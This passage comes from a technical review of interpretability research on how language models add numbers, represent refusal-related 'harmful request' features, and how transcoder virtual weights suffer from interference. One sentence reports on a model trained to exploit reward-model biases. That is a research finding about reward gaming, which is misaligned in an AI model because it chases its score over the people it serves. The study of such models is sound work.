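They began by replacing the activity of one part of the model at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem, to see which parts mattered. A few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers produced the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to explain most of the model's behaviour. Many of these neurons had recognisable patterns in their operand plots. For example, one was highly active on subtractions with answers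 between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those answers.

The researchers defined a set of rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in this range". They assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts on which it was most active overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the rule, scoring above 0.6 on their overlap measure. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. This is consistent with several rules working in parallel, so that when one is switched off, the others can often still produce the right answer.

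The addition features in Haiku look much like these neurons. Operand features correspond to neurons that respond to one number, and sum features to neurons that respond to the result. Ameisen and colleagues added the lookup-table step and the connections, turning the bag into what they call a "Graph of Heuristics". At least in the transcoder, the virtual weights explain how a feature for totals near 92 or one for totals ending in 5 gets its input, which can't be learned just from knowing that these features exist.

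Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the evidence rules out an algorithm, which is less clear. Their strongest evidence comes from the models' errors. They expected wrong answers when too few rules applied, but found that on average more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right. On the wrong sums, those neurons raised the correct answer slightly less. A reliable procedure should not fail in this way. But if a model always finds the correct final digit and always estimates the total closely enough, combining the two is a correct method for addition, even if each part alone is only a rule of thumb. Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, so "heuristic" describes its individual features better than the whole circuit.

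### Adding numbers like the hands of a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and reached a different account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of two-digit sums correctly. The first two were also in the study of heuristics, and the third is a later version of another model in that study, so the choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement.

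They found that a model's internal state for a number is close to a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

C is a matrix fitted to the model, and each period T gives one circle. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so all numbers with the same final digit share a position. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, the position for a final digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the same sum ends at 342 degrees, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error changes the answer by one or two, but the circle with period 10 can correct the final digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the name "Clock" for this method from earlier work on small models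 trained to do modular addition.

To test whether the helix matters, the researchers gave GPT-J one sum, then replaced its state at the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer for that other number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state and 6.13 when they used the best general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. They also tried to describe single neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a+b. With 1% of its neurons, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' real inputs with the fitted waves kept about 75% of that performance.

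The two accounts agree on much. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and some of their important features have operand plots like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But their features for numbers that start with 9 or 95 do not fit a small set of repeating waves. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some of their less important, roughly periodic features are side effects of the circular representation.

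The main gap in the trigonometric account is the step that combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b),

but they could not find this calculation in the model. It requires multiplying a property of one number by a property of the other, which a single unit that only adds its inputs cannot do. Lookup-table features offer one way to fill the gap, since a set of features that each handle one combination can approximate a product. On this reading, the helix describes how the numbers are stored and the lookup tables describe how the model combines them.

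A less favourable reading is that the transcoder has broken a smooth operation into pieces. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations take this possibility seriously in their 2025 review of this research. They note that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a shape such as a helix into many separate features. Their example is addition, where attribution graphs show lookup tables but do not seem to recover the helix. If this is right, the graph could give correct answers for all 10,000 sums and still misdescribe how the model stores and combines numbers.

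### Evidence from open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Haiku or 18L, so outside researchers have had to look for similar mechanisms in open models. Their results support the idea that models handle the final digit separately, but don't settle whether they use lookup tables.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B process different digit positions along separate pathways. The Llama and OLMo models can represent a number such as 147 as a single token, so tokenization alone cannot explain the separation. This supports the final-digit path in Haiku. However, the rest of Haiku's circuit works with approximate sizes, whereas a pathway for each digit position would treat the tens as another exact digit.

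The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for small parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that they could swap between prompts with predictable effects on the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap each input of a sum separately. Just after it, this no longer worked reliably, and they could swap the total instead. The addition therefore seems to happen largely in that MLP.

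They identified 28 neurons in it, about 0.2% of the total, that fall into clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To change the model's answers by turning the circles, the researchers had to enlarge them to ten times their normal size, which they took as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers do.

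This strongly supports a periodic account of addition but does not rule out lookup tables. Feucht and colleagues show each neuron's activity averaged over all prompts with the same total, which cannot distinguish a true sum neuron, which would respond equally to 6+8 and 5+9, from one that responds strongly to only one of them. Several lookup-table neurons in a single layer could also write a correct total together. However, Llama's MLP layers are gated, so its neurons are not subject to the parallelogram constraint that makes transcoder features need lookup tables.

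Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for evidence of the same 28 neurons in three open transcoders. Most of the transcoder features that write to the part of the stream used for the total were close copies of these neurons, with similar grid patterns in their operand plots. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The remaining features matched the neurons less well and had no strong effect, and the researchers consider them an artefact of training.

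Single neurons also show the grid patterns seen in addition features, so the patterns are not just an artifact of the transcoder. But the result also shows that a transcoder can add features that look relevant and have little effect. The evidence in both studies comes mainly from what neurons and features do and write, and from removing or replacing them. The evidence for the addition graph's central claim, that fixed connections run from particular lookup-table features to the right sum features, still comes from Anthropic's two models.

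### Why this graph was readable

Restricting the graph to features that are active on the same narrow task removed most of the interference, because it left out most pairs of features that are never active together. Virtual weights between such pairs can be large but have no effect in practice. Without the restriction, the same research team found virtual weights from the same transcoders mostly hard to understand.

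The addition graph is also easier to read because much of addition happens at one position, and virtual weights miss anything that attention heads carry between tokens. In a sum, attention mostly has to bring the two numbers to the "=" sign. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' total effect, and that most of these either delivered the two numbers or passed on the finished total. The model combines the numbers mainly in its MLP layers, which are the part that a transcoder replaces.

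The most important advantage may be that the researchers knew exactly what each feature did. When Ameisen and colleagues had only text examples to go by, they made many mistakes. They mistook a "6+9" feature for one that represented totals ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the examples. They also had trouble telling apart size features of different precision, and could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the data.

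The first of these mistakes would have hidden the main finding, the lookup-table step. If the "6+9" feature were labelled "ends in 5", its connection to the real "ends in 5" feature would look like a link between two copies of the same feature. The researchers caught the error because they could check the feature on every sum. They expected mislabelling to be a much worse problem for concepts such as refusal, where dozens of features may differ only slightly and no grid of all possible inputs exists.

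## Feature families, hubs and shared subcircuits outside arithmetic

Refusal is one of the few subjects outside arithmetic where researchers have traced connections in a global graph and reported that they made sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked at which earlier features feed Claude 3.5 Haiku's general "harmful request" features, and found features for particular kinds of harm. This is evidence for a feature family, a set of features with related meanings and similar connections. A global graph might also contain hubs, which are features with far more strong connections than most, and subcircuits that serve several tasks.

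Some of the evidence for these structures comes from the fixed weights, some from which features are active on which texts, and some from attribution graphs of single prompts.

### What feeds the harmful-request features

Anthropic first pretrains Haiku to predict ordinary text, then finetunes it to respond as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests. Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. An attribution graph can trace this refusal, but the graph covers only this request.

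Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections of a general harmful-request feature backward through the global graph to find out what else can lead to a refusal. The earlier features often responded to a specific harm or category of harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, and were mostly active in ordinary text. The general features were typically active in conversations, when the user asked for something harmful or inappropriate. Lindsey and colleagues also followed connections forward and reached refusal features in later layers.

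The researchers suggest that Haiku learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then connects them to general features that trigger a refusal. They mention that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But a transcoder can only learn features for what occurs in its training text, and ordinary text contains few refusals by an assistant, so these dictionaries might have had few refusal features whether or not finetuning created the connections. Comparing the weights before and after finetuning would be a more direct test.

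The evidence for this family combines weights with feature activity. The researchers used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which rescales a virtual weight by how strongly its two features are active together on real text. Two features that both respond to dangerous content will often be active together, so their connection can rank highly even if the virtual weight is modest.

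Like the virtual weight, TWERA leaves out the information that attention heads move between tokens. This matters for Haiku's harmful-request features, which are often active on the line break between the user's request and the reply, after the words that make the request harmful.

As a check, the team built attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public dataset, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. This is better evidence than the search from a single feature, because the team identified the features from their influence on the prompts before checking their connections in the global weights. A comparison group would make it more convincing, since features that are often active together on some other subject might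 be just as strongly connected.

The decoder vectors of these features fell weakly into several clusters with different meanings, so the team thinks refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" group together features with specialised roles at different depths.

### The same concept in layer after layer

Some families consist of one concept repeated through the layers. On a single prompt, for example, a CLT collapsed a chain of seven Copenhagen features to layer 1. For a capital-city analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The CLT's paths were also shorter on average across a set of ordinary prompts, though removing copies may not be the only reason.

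The copies may help preserve what early layers wrote. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, and layer normalisation then scales them down, so an early layer's output has less and less influence unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in 18L. In a global graph built from per-layer transcoders, we therefore expect many strong connections from a concept to its own copy. These connections look sensible but explain little about how the model gets from one concept to another.

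In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measured how many features carry over between layers. They built "Staircase" sparse autoencoders, in which the dictionary at each layer contains every feature from earlier layers plus a new block of the same size. They worked mainly with a four-layer, 216,000-parameter toy model trained on Shakespeare, and also tested GPT-2 small. At any given layer, about 55–75% of the active features came from earlier blocks.

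This count measures activity and doesn't directly measure weights. The design also encourages reuse. By the fourth block, three-quarters of the dictionary comes from earlier blocks, so a layer that used old and new features equally often would already reach 75%. Fillingham and colleagues found, however, that each layer tends to favor features from its own block. Training at a later layer can also adjust the features in earlier blocks, so an "earlier" feature may partly be a result of training at the later layer. When the researchers prevented these adjustments, the design did worse than ordinary autoencoders.

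Another reason not to apply the percentage to transcoders is that they approximate the MLPs, while these autoencoders mostly describe the residual stream. A concept can stay active in the residual stream through four layers without any later MLP computing it again.

### Are there hubs?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how connections are distributed across the features of a language model's global graph. There are only candidate hubs, such as the general harmful-request features, which take input from features for many kinds of harm.

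In attribution graphs for single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found that features responding to the conversation format directly activate "can't answer" features. Haiku apparently declines questions by default, unless features for a familiar name or a known answer suppress that response. In a second model, which had been trained to produce answers that reward models score highly, the format features also fed into features about those reward models' known biases. Nobody counted the format features' connections in either model.

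Two papers build graphs from language model features, but their links depend on the features' activity. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), each graph describes a single GPT-2 feature, and the nodes are tokens that occur around its strong activations. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that occur together across a collection of texts. It also uses transcoders to show which features support which others in a chosen passage.

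The closest measurement comes from a model of single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced connections from 4,065 features in one layer of that model. The average feature had 343 connections and the median 284. In total, 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000, and the most connected feature, which is related to reducing gene expression, had 2,138.

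Some features clearly have more connections than others, but the difference is moderate. The paper calls the distribution of connections heavy-tailed and compares it to scale-free networks, where a few hubs are disproportionately important, but its own figures fit that description poorly. A heavy tail usually shrinks more slowly than an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with the same average, 343, would put about 5.4% of features above 1,000 connections, three times as many as the study found.

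The same study also shows how much a connection count depends on the method. A more selective run followed 30 features through 12 later layers and found an average of 1,737 connections per feature, five times the average in the full run, which covered only three later layers. Per layer, the average was 145 in the selective run and 114 in the full run, so most of the gap comes from the number of layers covered. Early features in a global graph would have a similar advantage in connection counts because more layers come after them.

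A feature in a language model could have many connections for at least four reasons. The interesting one is that it serves a shared function, meaning that many parts of the model use its output or that it combines many different inputs.

The feature might also be active often. This doesn't change its virtual weights, but it changes any measure that takes activity into account. If two features are active independently, TWERA reduces to the virtual weight times the earlier feature's average activation. With the same virtual weights and the same strength when active, a feature active on one token in ten would then have outgoing values 100 times those of a feature active on one in a thousand. Lindsey and colleagues call many features in their graphs "boring". On addition prompts, for instance, many features seem to represent only that the text is about numbers.

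Long vectors can have a similar effect. Doubling the length of a feature's decoders doubles all its outgoing virtual weights and pushes more of them over any fixed cutoff. In a CLT this length is partly arbitrary. If we double a feature's encoder and its activation threshold, and halve its decoders, its activation doubles but what it writes to the residual stream stays the same. The reconstruction error doesn't change, and neither does the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used in training, which depends on the activation times the decoder's length. But every incoming virtual weight doubles and every outgoing one halves, so a feature could become a hub, or stop being one, with no change in what the replacement model computes.

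The remaining cause is interference. If the accidental weights it produces followed a normal distribution, about 3 in 100,000 would be more than four standard deviations above the average. A feature with 10 million possible connections would then have around 300 that look strong by chance. Features whose vectors point in crowded directions would have more.

To separate these causes, researchers could scale all encoders and summed decoders to a common length, then compare each feature only with others in the same layer that are active about as often. They could repeat the count using random vectors with the same overall statistics to see how many connections arise by chance. A feature that still stood out would be a good candidate for a hub with a shared function. To confirm this, researchers would need to remove its connections on texts from several unrelated tasks and check whether the later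 features' activations change.

### Addition features in tables and citations

The evidence for shared subcircuits is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues looked through texts that activate Haiku's "6+9" lookup-table feature, which helps the model reach totals ending in 5, and noticed that many did not involve written sums.

One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was most active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another was a business table in which costs rose by nearly $9,000 a row. The last two were $26,880 and $35,820, so the thousands went from 26 to 35.

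The feature was also active on academic citations, including "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's publication year is its volume number plus the year before the journal was founded. For *Polymer*, this is 36 + 1959 = 1995. The numbers being added end in 6 and 9, so the year ends in 5.

So far, the evidence is the feature's activity on selected texts. The researchers say that when it is active, there is often a reason to expect a number ending in 5, but they give no percentage.

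They then drew an attribution graph for the *Polymer* citation. It contained five features they recognised from simple sums and two groups of features about the journal. One group responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0. To test the graph, they suppressed the "6+9" lookup-table feature. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakened the sum and output features enough to change the prediction. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9+9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9+9 ends in 8.

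The swap is good evidence that Haiku calculates at least the last digit of the year in this citation. If the model were only reproducing a memorised citation, the swap would not be expected to produce 1998. But the result covers a single citation, and the team reports no such test for the tables. They also don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

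The virtual weight from "6+9" to "ends in 5" is fixed, so it is the same in a citation as in a sum. If the lookup-table feature is active in a new kind of text, its direct connections therefore apply there too. The feature's activity would not show this without the fixed weights. The team still needed a graph for the prompt to see whether the later feature became active.

The same result can also serve different purposes. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the features for 4+5 both push the model to output 9 and feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which represent the type of expression, help the second effect outweigh the first. This evidence again comes from one prompt.

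### Shared features across languages

Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three attribution graphs after the researchers had removed the nodes with less influence on the answer.

The researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language each time, which shows that the synonym features work across languages, though the researchers had to set them to six times their normal activation. In the French graph, one important step between the antonym features and the "large" features seemed to work by changing which positions the attention heads attend to, and their method cannot trace such changes.

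For a broader estimate, the researchers translated paragraphs on many subjects and counted the features active on both versions as a share of those active on either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. This overlap measures only activity, and the connections are less evenly shared across languages. Multilingual features often have stronger direct connections to English output words, while other languages depend more on their own output features.

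### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from a simple test. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

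In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. The sparsity penalty probably encourages this, because a single feature for "during" in medical texts can replace two features, one for the word and one for the subject, so fewer features have to be active at once. A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

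Splitting hides reuse because researchers usually recognise a shared mechanism by finding the same feature on different prompts. Suppose a model has one mechanism for choosing "during", and the dictionary splits it into a medical feature and a historical one. The attribution graphs for a medical prompt and a historical prompt would then have no "during" feature in common, even though the model used the same mechanism for both. The global graph would show two nodes, each with its own connections.

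The same process could affect the other structures. A hub might appear as ten features, each with an ordinary number of connections. A family might be a single concept that the dictionary has split into several features, in which case its number of members would depend partly on the dictionary's size.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the amount of generalisation they find is a lower bound. This holds if each shared feature has one meaning, but some have more than one. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. If such a feature also appeared in a text about business, it would falsely look like reuse.

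Alternatively, the model may really use different mechanisms for "during" in different contexts, in which case the narrow features are correct. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities. The review that Lindsey and colleagues wrote with researchers from other organisations describes the same uncertainty about rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as dedicated "-ent" features. The review leaves open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule into several features.

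A smaller dictionary would give more general features but capture less of what the model computes. Splitting affects some concepts more than others. For example, Haiku's "6+9" feature remained general enough to be active in sums, tables and citations.

### Grouping features by hand

Researchers handle splitting by grouping related features into a "supernode" and treating it as one unit. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They combined the three because all of them connect to the same later features and only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Grouping the various "during" features in the same way would make their shared mechanism visible again.

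Deciding which features belong in a group is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes those that promote similar outputs, and sometimes those with similar connections, depending on the claim they wanted to make. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by graph connections, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. They concede that their grouping is somewhat subjective and probably loses information.

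Grouping features by their connections can make an argument circular, because the features in a group will then have similar connections by construction. Group size also matters. In the acronym graph, the group for saying a D in the first position had six features, and the one for saying an A in the second had only one. Setting that single feature to the negative of its normal value barely changed the answer, and the team saw an effect only at five times that strength. Part of the difference between the two groups could come from how the dictionary happened to divide each concept.

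Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust a group until the experiment worked. Another team might still have drawn different groups, and intervening on a whole group does not show which of its members matter.

Manual grouping is also slow. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes it as a process of intuition and trial and error, and quotes an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to sort features into groups based on their descriptions. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a state before naming its capital, the method recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts.

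In that task, the researchers knew in advance which group to expect, but nobody knows whether "during" should have one group or several. Different features are also active on different prompts, so two graphs can each contain a group labelled "say 'during'" with no features in common, and the shared label is then the only evidence that the model did the same thing on both prompts.

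## Reading the whole graph: strong connections that make no sense

The addition circuit and the harmful-request features both come from small, selected parts of a global graph. Reading the whole graph is much harder, partly because of its size. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features in 17 layers (the model has no MLP in its first layer). About 5 × 10¹³ pairs of these features are in different layers, and each pair has a virtual weight. The strongest millionth would still be about 50 million connections, and checking one every ten seconds, day and night, would take 16 years. These estimates and the figures in the next paragraph are calculated from the number of features.

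A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Fifty million connections give each feature only five outgoing connections on average, and if we kept a tenth as many, at least half of the features would have none. Larger dictionaries make this worse because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features, and a dictionary with one billion would have 10,000 times as many pairs as the one for 18L.

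A graph of this size could still be useful if its strongest connections made sense, because a researcher could look up any feature and read only its strongest inputs and outputs.

### The "say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 18L with a feature that promotes the names of games. They plotted its largest positive and negative virtual weights, many of which connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The two connected features that made the most sense were another "say a game name" feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee. The first probably represents the same concept, so only the second helps much in understanding what the original feature does.

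This example covers only one feature, and the researchers judged its connections by reading descriptions of the features at the other end. A list like this could arise because the CLT learned poor features, because the descriptions are wrong, or because the connections are real properties of the network that do nothing useful. Ameisen and colleagues think the third, which they call interference, is the main cause.

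### How interference produces strong connections

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the CLT has features, so the features' vectors can't all be at right angles. As a result, what one feature writes overlaps slightly with what many unrelated features read.

Olah and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

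output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b).

The matrix W compresses the inputs x, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them back, so WᵀW contains the virtual weight from every input to every output. Ideally, each input would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to all the others.

In one version, the network arranges inputs in groups of five that share two dimensions, like the corners of a regular pentagon. Any two inputs in a group are 72 or 144 degrees apart. If their vectors have length 1, the weights between them are the cosines of these angles, 0.31 and −0.81. Only 5 of the 25 weights in each group are wanted, and the other 20 are interference. The outputs can still be nearly right when only one input is active, because ReLU sets the negative totals to zero and a constant b of −0.31 cancels the small positive ones.

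More training could not remove all 20 unwanted weights, because five separate connections need a matrix of rank 5 and a matrix that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most 2. Likewise, in a language model, the rank of the table of virtual weights between two layers of features can't exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, however many features there are.

This explains why interference exists, but not why it should be so common among the strongest weights. Another of Olah and colleagues' experiments suggests a reason. They gave the network two sets of 100 inputs, with inputs from different sets never active together. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within each set, and included some very large negative ones. This is probably because a negative weight onto a feature that should be inactive anyway does no harm, and neither does a positive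 one as long as the feature's threshold or its other inputs keep it inactive.

In a language model, a feature for game names and a feature for a point of contract law might never be active on the same token. Training would then do little to reduce a large weight between them. That weight could easily be larger than one between two features that are often active together, where any error would affect the model's predictions.

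Size is therefore a poor guide to which connections matter. In a further experiment, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a sparse set of connections between 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. They had chosen these connections themselves, so they could compare them with what the network learned. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped so much in size that no cut-off could separate them. The researchers had seen a similar overlap in a one-layer language model, in the connections from a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

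Interference weights are still part of the network. Some researchers suspect they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, perhaps by activating features that normally never occur together. Someone studying adversarial examples would want to keep these weights in the graph. Olah and colleagues think the weights can probably be ignored when studying a model's alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

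### A check on 1,000 features

To find out whether the game-name feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from 18L, with equal numbers from each layer. All of them had been active on the addition prompts and had survived pruning in the attribution graphs. They calculated all the virtual weights into and out of these features, including those to features unrelated to addition. They then ran about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training text and recorded which pairs were ever active on the same token.

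The researchers call a connection "unused" if its two features were never active together. If the later feature is never active when the earlier one is, a positive weight between them probably never affects the later feature. Most weights were small, and the small ones were very often unused. In many of the size ranges the researchers plotted, fewer than 10% of the weights were ever used.

That low figure is not surprising by itself. On average, 88 of the 10 million features are active per token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 114,000. If two such features were active independently, only about one pair in 90 would be active together even once in 150 million tokens.

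The largest positive weights are more informative. If a strong positive connection has a function, the earlier feature should sometimes help activate the later one, and both would then be active together. But Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile were unused. These are the strongest millionth of the connections, which a researcher would want to read first. With 10 million features in the dictionary, the sample would contain about 10 billion connections, and roughly 10,000 would be this strong.

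The team says this suggests interference but isn't conclusive, because 150 million tokens might have missed the texts where a connection matters. If the tokens were independent samples, we could be 95% confident that a pair of features that never occurred together in them does so on fewer than one token in 50 million. The researchers trained the largest CLT on about 3 billion tokens, so the pair could have occurred together up to 60 times during training. A connection used that rarely could matter for an unusual request, but it can't explain much of the model's ordinary behaviour.

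Their other caveat is that, although many large negative weights were also unused, this would be expected even without interference. A strong negative connection can work by keeping the later feature inactive whenever the earlier one is active, so the two are never active together.

The sample also helps to rule out poor features as the main explanation. These features came from the same task whose restricted graph was mostly readable, but the researchers now included the features' connections to everything else in the dictionary. However, the check measured only whether connections were used, not whether they made sense. Two features can be active together without the connection between them doing anything useful, so some of the used connections could be interference too. Testing this would require removing single weights and measuring the effect, which researchers have done only in very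 small models.

### Scoring connections by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to deal with interference. One is to restrict the graph to a narrow task, as they did for addition. The other is to keep the whole dictionary but account for how often and how strongly two features are active together.

The simpler version is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, with activations a_s and a_t, it is

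ERA_st = E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)] · V_st.

V_st is the virtual weight, and E is the average over all tokens in a dataset. The term 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the later feature, t, is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average amount s contributes directly to t, counting only tokens on which t is active. It resembles an average of many attribution graphs, without the paths through attention.

Features often respond to unrelated things when they are only weakly active, so the team preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

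TWERA_st = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) · V_st.

The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, weighted by the activation of the later one. Suppose the later feature is active on two tokens, with activations of 1 and 3, and the earlier feature has activations of 5 and 1 on the same tokens. The fraction is then (5 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 2. If the virtual weight is 0.5, TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

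Here is that pair next to two others, with invented numbers:

| Pair | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Related, sometimes active together | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Barely connected, very active together | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |

TWERA removes the unrelated pair, which had by far the largest weight. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same improvement when they ranked the game-name feature's connections by TWERA. Many more of the top connections made sense. The other game-name feature and the frisbee feature stayed, and many unrelated concepts disappeared.

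But the third pair now ranks first, although its virtual weight is only a fiftieth of the second pair's. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases in 18L, where connections with extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation and changes which connections seem important, as well as removing the large interference weights.

This weakens the evidence from the improved list. Features active on the same text usually concern related subjects, so any list that favours co-activation will tend to look sensible. It might look almost as sensible with random virtual weights. To measure how much the weights contribute, researchers could compare the TWERA list with one based on co-activation alone, or with one that uses shuffled weights.

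Some of the small weights may also reflect scaling rather than weak connections, because the length of a CLT feature's decoders is partly arbitrary. If we made the decoders of the earlier feature in the third pair 100 times as long and its activation a hundredth as strong, the TWERA would stay the same, but the weight would become 1 and the factor 2, so the pair would no longer look barely connected.

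Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA depends on the choice of texts. Two features that are often active together in computer code might never be active together in novels, so their score would change with the texts even though the virtual weight stays the same. A graph of TWERA values is therefore global only with respect to one dataset, and loses part of the advantage of reading fixed weights.

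In toy models, researchers can check such scores against the right answer. Olah and colleagues compared the raw virtual weight with three alternatives that take little compute: versions of ERA and TWERA, and a count of how often a connection has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it noticeably increased the network's error. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the useful effect a score recovered rather than how many of the real weights it found. Missing many slightly useful connections matters less than missing a few important ones. They described these results as very preliminary, and a toy network with independent, known features avoids most of the difficulties of a language model.

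### Inhibition

Any score based on co-activation will miss the strongest inhibition, which leaves those connections out of the graph. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a familiar-name feature has a virtual weight of −6 onto a "can't answer" feature and always silences it. The two are then never active together, so the factor and TWERA are both 0, as for the unrelated pair in the table. If the suppression were only partial, both features would sometimes be active and the score would be negative.

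*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains the problem in terms of the threshold. Scores like ERA measure contributions only when the later feature is active, so they miss connections that keep it inactive. Detecting this inhibition requires calculating how active the later feature would have been without the connection, which the note does for a one-layer model.

Looking for inhibition would take far more computation in a large model. To calculate TWERA for 18L, researchers only have to consider pairs among the 88 or so features active on each token, or about 3,800 pairs. To look for inhibition, they would have to compare each active feature with the millions of inactive ones in later layers, or hundreds of millions of pairs per token.

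Using the raw virtual weights instead does not help much, because their negative values also include interference. In the toy network with two sets of inputs, very large negative weights appeared between the sets even though the researchers had already made sure that inputs from the two sets never occurred together. A large negative weight between two features that are never active together therefore doesn't show that the first keeps the second inactive.

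Attribution graphs have a related problem, because by default they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing pairs of similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Both approaches involve running the model on chosen prompts, and neither gives a general filter for the global graph. Ameisen and colleagues consider inactive features a deep challenge that moving to global analysis may not solve.

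### Connections through attention

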